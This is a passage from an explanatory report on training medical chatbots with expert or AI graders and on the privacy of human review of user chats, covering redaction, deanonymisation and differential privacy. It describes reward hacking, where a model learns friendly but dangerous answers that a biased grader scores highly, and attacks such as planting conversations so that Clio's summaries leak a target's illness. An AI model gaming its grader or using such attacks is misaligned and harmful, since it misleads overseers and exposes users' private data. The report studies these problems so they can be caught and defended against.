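A random sample of expert judgments can also correct the grader's average. Suppose the grader passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of these answers, the grader passes 81% and doctors pass 72%, so the developer subtracts nine points and estimates that 71% of all the answers are acceptable. This correction works for measuring a model but helps much less in training, because the developer still doesn't know which of the 10,000 verdicts are wrong.

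### Choosing which answers experts see

In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), an AI model first makes every preference comparison, and people then correct the ones most likely to be wrong. To find them, the researchers trained a reward model on the AI's choices and looked for pairs where it scored the rejected response higher. Those choices conflict with the general pattern, so they are probably mistakes. The method automatically reverses the most extreme ones, sends others to people, and trains a new reward model, counting each human judgment four times. It then repeats the process.

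The team tested this on two public collections of human comparisons, one of chatbot conversations and one of summaries of Reddit posts. With human judgments on 6% of the conversation pairs, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, up from the AI's 74.7%. With 7% of the summary pairs, it reached 88.0%, up from 78.8%. The average gain in accuracy per human judgment was 15.9 times as large on the conversations, and 5.3 times as large on the summaries, as when the researchers chose the pairs at random. In a similar test without human judgments, five rounds of the same process raised accuracy on the conversations only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

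These savings are probably too optimistic for a developer that hires doctors. Xu and colleagues used existing judgments instead of collecting new ones, after a reward model had reversed 25% of them in one collection and 20% in the other to remove suspected mistakes. The "human" answers therefore already fitted what a reward model could learn, which favours a method that uses reward models to find errors. The reversals seem to have corrected more mistakes than they created, since a language model trained on the altered judgments performed better. Even 6% of a large collection is also a lot of work, in this case about 9,700 comparisons, nearly as many as in the worked budget for doctors.

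Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving came partly from a different way of selecting pairs. The language model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt. One hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predicted the winner of every possible pair, and the algorithm requested a judgment on the pair where their predictions varied most. For example, when a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the algorithm selected "positive" and "Neutral" over "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because comparing the latter two would have provided almost no information.

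Asghari and colleagues also predict that one million choices would work as well as a billion, a thousandfold reduction. That prediction extends two curves far beyond the data, and they estimate the gains in earlier work on active selection at two to five times. Their method also selects only the answers, not the questions, so it wouldn't tell a developer whether to use a doctor's next hour on drug interactions or on rashes.

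Both methods send experts the hard cases, which are the ones they disagree on most. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians usually agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. If selection cuts 10,000 comparisons to 1,000 but each needs three doctors instead of one, the number of expert judgments falls by 70% instead of 90%.

Selection can also miss mistakes that the AI makes consistently. *RLTHF* looks for choices that break the AI's usual pattern, and a consistent mistake is part of that pattern. If the AI always prefers the friendlier answer about drug interactions, the reward model will learn to do the same, and none of those pairs will look suspicious. Xu and colleagues had people check some of the choices that the reward model was most confident about, but these made up less than 0.1% of the data.

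### When the grader's errors lean one way

An AI grader can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be a poor substitute for them. Suppose each doctor picks the better of two answers 75% of the time and makes mistakes at random. If three doctors vote, the majority is right 84% of the time. A reward model trained on thousands of their choices will also learn to prefer the better answers, because the doctors pick the better answer more often than not on every kind of question.

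Suppose an AI grader is also right 75% of the time, but its mistakes all fall on questions where the worse answer is friendlier. Running it three times on one of these questions gives the same wrong choice each time, and training the reward model on more of its judgments reinforces the higher scores for friendlier answers. The language model then learns to write friendly, dangerous answers because they score well. As these answers become more common, the grader is wrong more often than it was when the developer tested it.

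*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of such a lean. Two groups of physicians and GPT-5.1 judged whether answers to Chinese medical questions met the same 82,500 criteria. GPT-5.1 agreed with the physicians nearly as well as the two groups agreed with each other, with an average macro F1 of 0.76 compared with 0.77. But the physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3% of the criteria as met, while GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9%.

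A grader that is equally strict about everything does little damage in training, because training depends only on the differences between scores. When Zheng and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 with a grader trained on physicians' verdicts, four of the top five models remained in the top five. A grader does harm when it is stricter about some types of criterion than others. *MeditronFO* found that the gap between its grader's scores and OpenAI's varied in this way, so subtracting a constant could not remove it. A model trained on such scores can raise them by writing more of whatever the grader marks leniently. Farrow and colleagues cite a study in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less accurate.

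The contrast with people is a matter of degree. AI graders also make some random errors. When Hisada and colleagues had a grader judge the same answers twice on identical criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed. Doctors can also share a mistake, especially if they trained in the same country. One translated HealthBench rubric required answers about chest pain to give Brazil's emergency numbers, and all 54 answers from 18 models failed that criterion. After physicians replaced them with Japan's number, 48 passed.

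Using AI graders from different companies may help less than using different doctors. Hisada and colleagues' two main graders, from Alibaba and Google, agreed 86% of the time. If each were right about 85% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree only about 74% of the time, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

Training the grader on experts' verdicts can reduce its bias. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on about 52,000 physician judgments, and its macro F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.83, well above that of the much larger GPT-5.1. They tested it on answers from models it had not seen in training, but not on answers from a model trained to get high scores from it.

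### Regrading a fixed sample after each round

A developer can catch a growing bias by having doctors judge the latest model's answers to a fixed set of questions after each round of training. These questions must stay out of training, or the model may learn the answers to them. The doctors need to judge new answers each time, because a grader that judged an earlier model's answers well may fail on the latest model's.

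For example, the developer sets aside 200 medical questions. After each round, the new model and the previous one answer them. A doctor and the AI grader then independently choose the better answer to each question, without knowing which model wrote it. Removing model names from the files doesn't always hide the source. Patwardhan and colleagues did this in GDPval, but Grok's output sometimes included its name.

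The table shows invented results in which the grader and the doctors agree on exactly 150 of the 200 pairs every time.

| Training round | Grader prefers the new model | Doctors prefer the new model | Disagreements where the grader favours the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 108 | 26 of 50 |
| 3 | 128 | 114 | 32 of 50 |
| 5 | 146 | 104 | 46 of 50 |

Agreement stays at 75% throughout, so a developer watching only that figure would not notice a problem. In the other columns, the grader's scores show steady progress, but the doctors see almost none by round 5. If the 50 disagreements were random, between 18 and 32 of them would favour the new model about 95% of the time. Round 3 is at the edge of that range, and round 5 is far outside it. The developer should then stop training on the grader's scores and read the 46 pairs to find out what the grader is rewarding.

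At half an hour per comparison, 200 comparisons take 100 hours. In the first round, a second doctor should also judge every pair, to measure how often doctors agree on these questions. Six rounds then take 700 hours, which is 14% of the time one doctor would need to judge 10,000 pairs. Those hours cost $25,900 at $37 an hour or $126,000 at $180, before the vendor's margin.

A sample of 200 questions measures agreement to within about six percentage points, so it would miss a small change. Halving that margin would take 800 questions and cost four times as much. Keeping every judgment is a cheaper improvement. After six rounds, the developer has 1,200 pairs labeled with a doctor's choice and can test any new grader on them without paying for another hour.

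There is little published evidence on how early such a check would catch a failing grader. Hisada and colleagues compared nine graders in a similar way, but they tested each grader once, before using it, on answers from a single model. A fixed set of questions also becomes outdated as guidelines change and users ask about new drugs. The developer will have to replace some questions from time to time, and results on the new ones won't be comparable with earlier rounds.

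## Deciding whether people may read real user conversations

Outdated test questions are best replaced with questions users are asking now. A doctor writing a test question about warfarin will probably name both warfarin and ibuprofen and ask whether they are safe together. A real user might mention a blood clot at the start of a conversation, spend ten messages on holiday plans and then ask what to take for a headache. A model that does not take the clot into account may recommend ibuprofen, and the doctor's one-line question would not expose that mistake.

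Real and invented prompts can also give opposite results, as they did for the twelfth version of Meta's character model. The real prompts were the worse guide in that case, but a developer who had only invented prompts would not have known that the results differed.

OpenAI uses people to find such failures. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, from leaked documents, that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate its replies. Their work includes training ChatGPT not to present itself as a person and to be less sycophantic (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). Both faults probably show up most in long, personal conversations, which paid graders would find hard to invent.

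People who read real conversations may lack the expertise to judge them. Nieman Lab describes a worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, who rates anonymised chats from products like Meta AI or ChatGPT against a rubric. Most of her projects pay $17 to $20 an hour, about half the lowest platform median for medical work. She can check whether a cover letter matches a job advert, but the chats often turn to mathematics or health. A developer that wants a sound judgment on warfarin still has to pay a doctor, who then also reads the user's private conversation.

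### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a user called Maria tells ChatGPT that she has taken warfarin since a blood clot in March. She also says she has had a headache since arguing with her husband, Daniel, who is hiding his methadone treatment from the school where he teaches. She asks whether she can take ibuprofen. OpenAI's help pages and Cox's documents show roughly what would happen to this conversation.

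| Step | What happens | Who can see the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's screen | Maria types and the model answers | Maria and anyone who can open her account |
| Storage | OpenAI saves the conversation with her account | Authorised staff and vendors who have an approved reason |
| Selection | OpenAI picks it for grading | Potentially the staff who run the selection |
| Filtering | A model tries to remove personal information | Potentially the staff who check the filter |
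| Vendor | The conversation becomes a task in a dashboard | Contractors with access to the task |
| Review | A contractor reads it and rates several replies | The contractor, who may also see a summary of Maria's earlier use |
| Training | The ratings help to change the model | Potentially the staff who handle the training data |

OpenAI says authorised staff and vendors may open a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters and to improve the model. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. The company says it logs all access and trains those with access in security and privacy. It does not explain on its help pages how it chooses conversations for grading.

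The filter is a version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. OpenAI says it can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references. In Maria's conversation, it might delete both names but keep the description of a teacher on methadone whose wife had a blood clot in March. A colleague of Daniel's might recognise the couple from those details, though a stranger probably would not.

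The contractor chooses a task from the dashboard, reads the prompt or the whole conversation, summarises what the user wants, and then rates and criticises a set of replies. The dashboard does not show the username, but it sometimes shows a "user memories summary", which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they may live. If Maria's summary mentioned her town and the swimming club she coaches, the contractor would know more about her than the conversation contained. Contractors have instructions to escalate tasks that contain personal information, which they can do only after reading it.

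Maria may not be able to undo any of this. OpenAI deletes a chat within 30 days of the user clearing it, unless the company has to keep it for legal or security reasons or has already removed identifying details and separated the chat from the account. A copy prepared for grading could fall under the second exception.

Reviewers are unlikely to read any one user's chats. If 500 reviewers each read 30 conversations a day for 250 days, they would read 3.75 million a year. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so even if every conversation came from a different person, reviewers would reach about one user in 240. But 3.75 million is still a lot of private conversations. Two days after Cox's article, two users filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position. They allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy and let outside companies review millions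 of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

### What reviewers have seen

In August 2025, four contract workers told Business Insider about reading users' chatbot conversations for Meta. Meta had hired them through Outlier and Alignerr, which recruit people to train AI. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* reports that the four repeatedly saw chats containing users' names, phone numbers, email addresses, gender and hobbies, and that two had seen selfies users sent to the chatbot.

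Some users had typed these details themselves, often while talking to the chatbot as they would to a friend or romantic partner, but Meta had supplied some of them alongside the chats. The workers also said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other Silicon Valley companies (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*).

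Meta replied that it has "strict policies that govern personal data access for all employees and contractors". It said it deliberately limits what contractors see and instructs them how to handle any personal information they come across. It also said that contractors on projects to personalise its AI may see certain personal information, and that its published privacy policies and AI terms allow this. It said unauthorised sharing or misuse violates its rules on any project.

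Little in the reply contradicts what the workers described. If a project is meant to teach a chatbot to use what Meta knows about a person, graders need some of that information to judge the result. The exposure was therefore partly a design choice, and a better filter would not have prevented it.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that journalists who saw some of the chat data identified at least one user. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident, its term for harm that has already happened, because contractors had seen intimate and identifying data.

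Human review of private recordings is older than chatbots. Smith lists 2019 reports that Apple's contractors regularly heard very sensitive Siri recordings, that thousands of Amazon's workers reviewed Alexa clips, and that Microsoft's contractors heard children whose Xbox consoles had switched on by accident. Those users at least knew their devices were listening for commands.

People filmed by someone else's glasses have no such warning. In February 2026, workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, told two Swedish newspapers that they labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses that showed people having sex, undressing, using the toilet and handling bank details. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reports that Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared, and that Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108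 employees on 16 April. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama said nobody had told it of any failure, and a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement accused Meta of retaliation. Whatever the reason, reviewers elsewhere now have grounds to fear that reporting a privacy problem could lead to mass redundancies.

Data can also leak without any reviewer misusing it. Dina reported that Mercor lost Meta's business because of a security breach. Whatever that breach exposed, a developer that lets a vendor store conversations depends on the vendor's security. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the conversations on its own servers and letting reviewers only view them on a screen, although a reviewer can still photograph the screen.

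### What developers' rules allow

King and colleagues at Stanford University analysed 28 documents that six US developers had published about their chatbots. They concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, they inferred this from a notice in the chatbot itself because the company's written policies did not address it. Their findings describe the rules as of May 2025, plus a later change by Anthropic.

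The table combines the study's account of Google's and Meta's rules with the rules OpenAI and Anthropic had published by the second half of 2026. Google's and Meta's rules may have changed since the study.

| | OpenAI (2026) | Anthropic (2026) | Google (May 2025) | Meta (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on consumer chats by default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opt-out | A setting, for new conversations | A setting, for old and new chats | No clear route | No clear route |
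| Human review | Authorised staff and vendors | A small number of staff involved in training | Human reviewers read some chats | Policies do not discuss it, but contractors read chats |
| Retention | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years for training | 18 months by default; 3 years for reviewed chats | As long as Meta needs the data |
| A feedback click releases the whole conversation despite an opt-out | Yes | Yes | Not stated, but Google trains on feedback | Not stated |

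King and colleagues are inconsistent about Google's opt-out. They count Google among the developers that offer one, but they also write that neither Google nor Meta gives users a clear way to opt out. The distinction makes little practical difference to a user who can't find the setting.

Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded that since September 2025 Anthropic may train on a user's chats unless the user turns the setting off. Before then, it did so only if the user had turned the setting on. Anthropic describes its rule as using chats "if you allow us", which sounds as if users have to opt in.

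The two companies' opt-outs also cover different data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out stops training on new conversations. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that turning the setting off also keeps earlier chats out of future training. Neither setting can remove a chat's influence from a finished model, and Anthropic also leaves the data in training runs that have already started.

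Both companies make exceptions to the opt-out. OpenAI may train on sessions in its Trusted Access programmes, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity, even when the user has turned training off. Anthropic may improve its safety models using chats that its safety systems have flagged, and it keeps those chats for up to two years. Users can keep a single conversation out of training by opening a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude, though OpenAI may hold a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

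The exception for feedback is the easiest one to trigger by accident. Suppose Maria has opted out and then clicks thumbs-down because the chatbot recommended ibuprofen. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company may now train on the entire conversation, including what she wrote about Daniel. Anthropic likewise stores the whole conversation for up to five years, and separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. Its notice on model training lists feedback separately from chats that users have allowed it to train on. Developers have a good reason to want the surrounding text, because a vote on the last answer is hard to interpret without the earlier mention of a clot. But they could ask before taking it, or let the user send only the last few messages.

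OpenAI excludes business customers' content from training by default, including content from ChatGPT for Healthcare. If a hospital asks about a patient's warfarin, its question is therefore excluded by default, but if the same patient asks at home, the question can be used for training unless the patient opts out. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system.

### Lawful basis

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have one of six legal grounds for each use of personal data. Chatbot developers usually rely on contract, consent or legitimate interests.

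Contract is a poor legal basis for human review. It covers only what a company needs to do to provide the service, and the chatbot can answer Maria without a contractor reading her question afterwards. Consent must be informed, specific and given by a clear action, so a setting that is on by default does not count.

The remaining ground is legitimate interests, which Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists among its usual grounds alongside contract. A developer relying on it has to pass three tests. The developer must have a genuine interest, such as making medical answers safer. It must show that human reading is necessary because a less intrusive method would not achieve the same purpose. And the user's interests must not outweigh the developer's, which depends partly on what users reasonably expect.

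OpenAI would probably find the last test the hardest to meet. Cox saw prompts in which users asked ChatGPT not to share the content, and a person who works with the prompts did not think users would imagine a contractor analysing them. A prominent warning would change those expectations, so whether the legal ground holds depends partly on the quality of the notice.

In the US, by contrast, no general federal privacy law requires a company to have a legal ground before it collects personal data. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which King and colleagues consider the strongest state law, does not prohibit collection. The main constraint is that a company's practices must match what it has told people.

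### Notice

The GDPR requires a company to tell people, when it collects their data, what it will use the data for and what kinds of outsiders will receive it. This duty covers a vendor that receives chats without names, even if the vendor cannot tell who wrote them, under the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). An EU body that deals with failing banks had collected comments from shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte in coded form, without having told the commenters that it would. The court held that the duty to inform applies at the time of collection and depends on whether the collector can identify the person. The case arose under the EU institutions' own data rules, which closely match the GDPR.

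In *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, Constantin (2026) applies the ruling to Project Lily and concludes that OpenAI owed users this information when it collected their chats. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their conversations, but pointed to a help page after publication. Its help pages say that staff and vendors may read chats to improve the model. It is unclear whether a help page is prominent enough, since the GDPR also requires the information to be clear and easy to find.

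King and colleagues needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices, and found that most of the developers put important facts outside their main privacy policy. They question whether this complies with the CCPA, which requires a comprehensive policy.

The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers. It has ordered three companies that trained AI systems on personal information to delete the data and the resulting algorithms, though by 2025 it had not ordered a large chatbot developer to do so. Losing a model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to train would cost a developer far more than most fines.

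### Sensitive data and children

The GDPR treats health information as a special category of data, along with details such as a person's religion, politics and sex life. A company may use such data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not on the list. The most realistic exception for a developer that wants contractors to read Maria's question is her explicit consent.

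Health conversations are hard to remove from the sample because people mention illness while asking about work, travel or cooking. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the stricter rule applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. On a strict reading, a developer would need explicit consent for nearly any large sample of ordinary conversations.

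American law gives users less protection. The federal health privacy law binds hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors, and generally does not apply to what people type into a consumer chatbot. California lets people limit how companies use and disclose their sensitive information, but only if they ask. The context in a conversation can also make a disclosure more sensitive than its legal category suggests. King and colleagues give the example of a person with HIV whose conversation may also reveal that the infection came from injecting drugs.

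Children cannot legally consent to training on their chats, yet four of the six developers in the study appeared to include those chats. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in, and Anthropic did not accept users under 18 but did not check ages at signup. In October 2026, OpenAI faced a proposed class action over its collection of children's data, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A developer that cannot tell which users are children should assume that its reviewers will read some children's conversations.

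### People who never used the chatbot

Daniel has no account or setting to turn off, and he doesn't know that his wife mentioned him. The GDPR still protects him, and information about his methadone treatment is as sensitive as information about her warfarin. Maria can give explicit consent for her own health information but not for his.

A company that obtains data about someone from another person normally has to inform the person the data is about. It is exempt if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and a developer with millions of conversations would probably rely on that exemption. Anthropic's notice on model training says that non-users also have rights over their data, but that carrying out their requests can be complex. Daniel could ask what the developer holds on him, but he would first have to suspect that it held anything. Once the developer has removed his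 name, it may be unable to find the conversation.

California law gives Daniel even less protection, because its right to deletion covers only information that a company collected from the person making the request, and Daniel's information came from Maria.

### Handing conversations to a vendor

Under the GDPR, a developer that sends conversations to a vendor remains responsible for them. The contract must restrict the vendor to the developer's instructions, bind its workers to confidentiality, require adequate security and provide for the data to be deleted or returned when the work ends. The vendor also needs the developer's permission before passing the work to another company, which matters because one platform may recruit through another. California requires a comparable contract. If the vendor could use the chats for its own purposes, sending them might legally count as selling or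 sharing them, which users can refuse.

If the reviewers work outside Europe, the developer needs a further legal basis for transferring conversations to them. This can be a decision by the European Commission that the country protects data adequately, or standard contract terms that the Commission has approved. Anthropic relies on both. The requirement applies even if the text stays on a European server, because regulators also treat a vendor's remote access from another country as a transfer.

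These rules reduce the savings from hiring the reviewers with the lowest hourly rates. A developer that pays physicians in another country $8 an hour also has to pay for legal work, secure access and inspections, and much of that cost is the same for 300 conversations as for 10,000.

### When human reading is defensible

A developer can make a reasonable case for showing real conversations to people if it meets all of these conditions:

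- The user has agreed on a screen that says plainly that people, including outside contractors, may read the conversation. The setting starts in the off position, and health information needs its own explicit consent.
- The developer has a specific question that invented prompts and automatic analysis have failed to answer, and takes only as many conversations as the question requires.
- Reviewers see the filtered text and nothing else. Summaries of earlier chats, profile details and photographs stay out unless the user has agreed to share them for that project.
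- Reviewers work on the developer's own system, which records what they open, and they can report a privacy problem without risking their jobs.
- Withdrawing consent or deleting a chat also removes the copy prepared for review. This means that the developer has to keep a protected link between the copy and the account until the work is finished.
- The developer regularly checks how many conversations still contain identifying details after filtering, and stops if the number exceeds a limit it set in advance.

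None of the four companies in the table meets the first condition for ordinary consumer chats, because all four train on them by default.

Even the strictest version of these rules would not protect Daniel, who cannot consent. Removing every mention of another person would protect him but ruin many of the conversations most worth reading, such as those about a sick parent or a violent partner. Reviewers also cannot forget a conversation they have already read if the user later withdraws consent.

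The conditions also weaken the reason for reading conversations. People who agree to let strangers read their chats probably have less to hide, or share less once they have agreed. The sample would then include plenty of requests for cover letters but too few conversations about addiction, debt or suicidal thoughts, where a bad answer does the most harm. If the warning also makes other users more guarded, some will leave out facts that the chatbot needs. A user who doesn't want a contractor to know about her blood clot may ask about ibuprofen without mentioning that she takes warfarin, and get a dangerous answer when the model would otherwise have warned her against combining the two.

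## Learning from conversations without showing them to reviewers

A developer can sometimes learn from Maria's conversation without having people read it. It can remove the details that identify her, show its staff only summaries of large groups of conversations, generate artificial conversations for experts to grade, or leave the text on her phone. Each option generally protects her privacy better than the one before it, but makes it harder to find out exactly what the model did wrong.

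OpenAI redacts the conversations it sends to contractors, and Anthropic uses grouped summaries to study how people use Claude. The evidence for artificial conversations and on-device training comes mainly from research papers, and it is unclear whether any large developer uses either to train a chatbot on users' feedback.

### Removing names and numbers

Redaction aims to hide the user's identity from whoever reads the text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text*, OpenAI's Privacy Filter detects eight categories of data, including names, addresses and passwords, but it works less well on text that isn't in English and doesn't guarantee legal anonymity. OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses, so someone still has to read the text in those cases.

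Suppose Maria writes the message below, and a filter replaces the names and the town with words in capitals.

> I'm NAME and I've been on warfarin since a clot in March, the same week my swimmers won TOWN its first county title. My husband NAME teaches chemistry and hasn't told the school he's on methadone. We had a row and now my head is splitting. Can I take ibuprofen?

A web search for clubs that won their first county swimming title in March might find three. Local newspapers might name the coaches, and a school's staff page might list a chemistry teacher with the same surname as one of them. The searcher would then know who Maria and Daniel are and what drugs they take. Removing the title, the month and the job would protect them better, and a doctor could still answer the question. In another conversation, though, the answer might depend on a date or an occupation.

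In December 2025, Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned a publication and had a language model search the web for it. The model found the publication in six cases. The search took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50 per interview, whereas such a search used to take a skilled investigator hours. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to publication and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

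In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried their system on 33 of the scientists and judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly. They could check their results properly on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. After the researchers removed direct identifiers from these profiles, the system identified 67% of the users, for $1 to $4 each. People who publish their identity are easier to find than most, so the rate for ordinary users would be lower. The system also named the wrong person 25 times, and a mistake like that would attach Maria's and Daniel's secrets to strangers.

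*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up when checked. At that rate, 10,000 redacted conversations would expose about 340 people, although ordinary chats may contain fewer searchable details than interviews about work.

To compare defences, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. They tested 12 configurations of AI models on 143 of these interviews, in which at least one configuration had already identified the person.

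| Defence | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names and similar items | 62.0% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the text | 45.9% |
| Remove phrases that a model trained on earlier attacks marks as risky | 35.1% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |

Even with names masked, at least one configuration identified 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing details with false ones worked best on average, but a false age or start date could change the right medical advice. Cutting off reviewers' web access would reduce the risk but not remove it. Without web access, three models still identified between 15% and 28% of the 822 interviews from what they had learned in training.

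Removing the account name does not reliably hide a chat's author from the developer either, because the developer can compare the chat with the user's earlier ones. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) matched real, redacted chats to earlier ones by the same person. They linked at least one chat for 50–75% of about 30 programmers and for up to 10% of a general chatbot's users, while wrongly matching 10% of people who had no earlier chats on file. Rewriting the text to disguise its style made almost no difference.

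A model may also identify people without being asked to. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented cases, and Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 while doing a harmless task. A model can infer personal traits even when it doesn't identify anyone. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) removed messages in which 1,057 ChatGPT users described themselves. A model still inferred their countries and genders with scores of 0.86 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect, though it misclassified half of the women as men.

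Redaction therefore protects Maria from a contractor who only reads her message, but much less from one who pastes it into a search tool.

### Showing people only groups of conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic analyses large numbers of conversations while its analysts see only descriptions of groups. The company now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Maria's conversation would go through these steps:

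1. Claude answers set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. For Maria, the answer might be "asks whether a painkiller is safe with a blood thinner".
2. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts answers with similar numbers into the same group.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
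4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes groups that still reveal private information.
6. Claude sorts the groups into broader categories, which an analyst can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues had a model check for private information at three stages of processing a sample of 5,000 conversations. It found details that could identify a person or a small organisation in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model was 98% accurate on a separate set of test cases. The whole process cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, which is less than the cost of one usable medical comparison in the worked budget.

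Anthropic still uses the system. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.5% of US conversations concerned elections or voting. The results can also guide training. Willison, in *Clio*, quotes Anthropic staff as saying that they look for topics on which Claude refuses too often, then generate artificial examples on those topics and hire people to write others. They do not train on users' conversations for this purpose. A developer could do the same with drug interactions. If many users ask about painkillers and blood thinners, a doctor can write new questions and grade the model's answers without reading anything Maria wrote.

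But the doctor would have to guess how the model fails. Staff checked 200 of Clio's conversation summaries and found 96% accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests. A conversation that starts with a blood clot, moves to holiday plans and ends with a headache is of this type. Clio also drops anything too rare to form a group, however dangerous it is.

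The wording of the set questions causes further errors. If a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one, even when there was none. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. Outside researchers in Anthropic's trial programme first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there grouped Claude conversations misleadingly.

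These protections apply to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to find abuse, it leaves out the minimum group size and the final check, and can trace results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff may then read conversations the company has flagged.

Clio also relies on several imperfect filters to protect privacy, with no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system that contained artificial medical chats among real public ones. They planted conversations designed to make the group descriptions reveal a target's illness. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, with almost no false results.

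In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic argues that this attack is impractical on the real system because attackers would not know a study's dates or questions in advance, and their conversations would have to be selected by random sampling. The company also reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published group descriptions and failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit did not cover planted conversations, and that opening the system to outside researchers gives more people the means and motive to plant them.

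Random sampling is a strong defence for a broad study. If a developer samples one conversation in 1,000, Maria's has a 0.1% chance of being included, and an attacker would have to plant a huge number of conversations to get enough of them selected. The developer would lose that defence if it analysed every conversation about warfarin, which is the kind of study it would want for improving medical answers.

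### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy replaces trust in filters with a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on one person's data. Take two collections of data, D₁ and D₂, that differ only in Maria's record, and a calculation M that includes some randomness. Following the definition in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of collections and every set of possible results S,

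P(M(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) is in S)

A looser version adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side. If ε is 0, the result reveals nothing about Maria's record. If ε is ln 3 (about 1.1), changing her record can make any result at most three times as likely. If ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times. The claim that a system is differentially private therefore means little unless the developer also states ε.

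The simplest application is to votes. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses randomised response, which reports the user's true vote with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and the opposite vote otherwise. For ε = ln 3, the probability of reporting the true vote is 3/4. Maria's phone could achieve this by flipping two virtual coins and reversing her vote if both land heads. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that she disliked an answer, seeing a thumbs-down from her phone raises that estimate only to 25%.

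The developer can still work out what users as a group think. If p is the true share of positive votes, the share of positive reports is q = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

p = (q − 0.25) / 0.5

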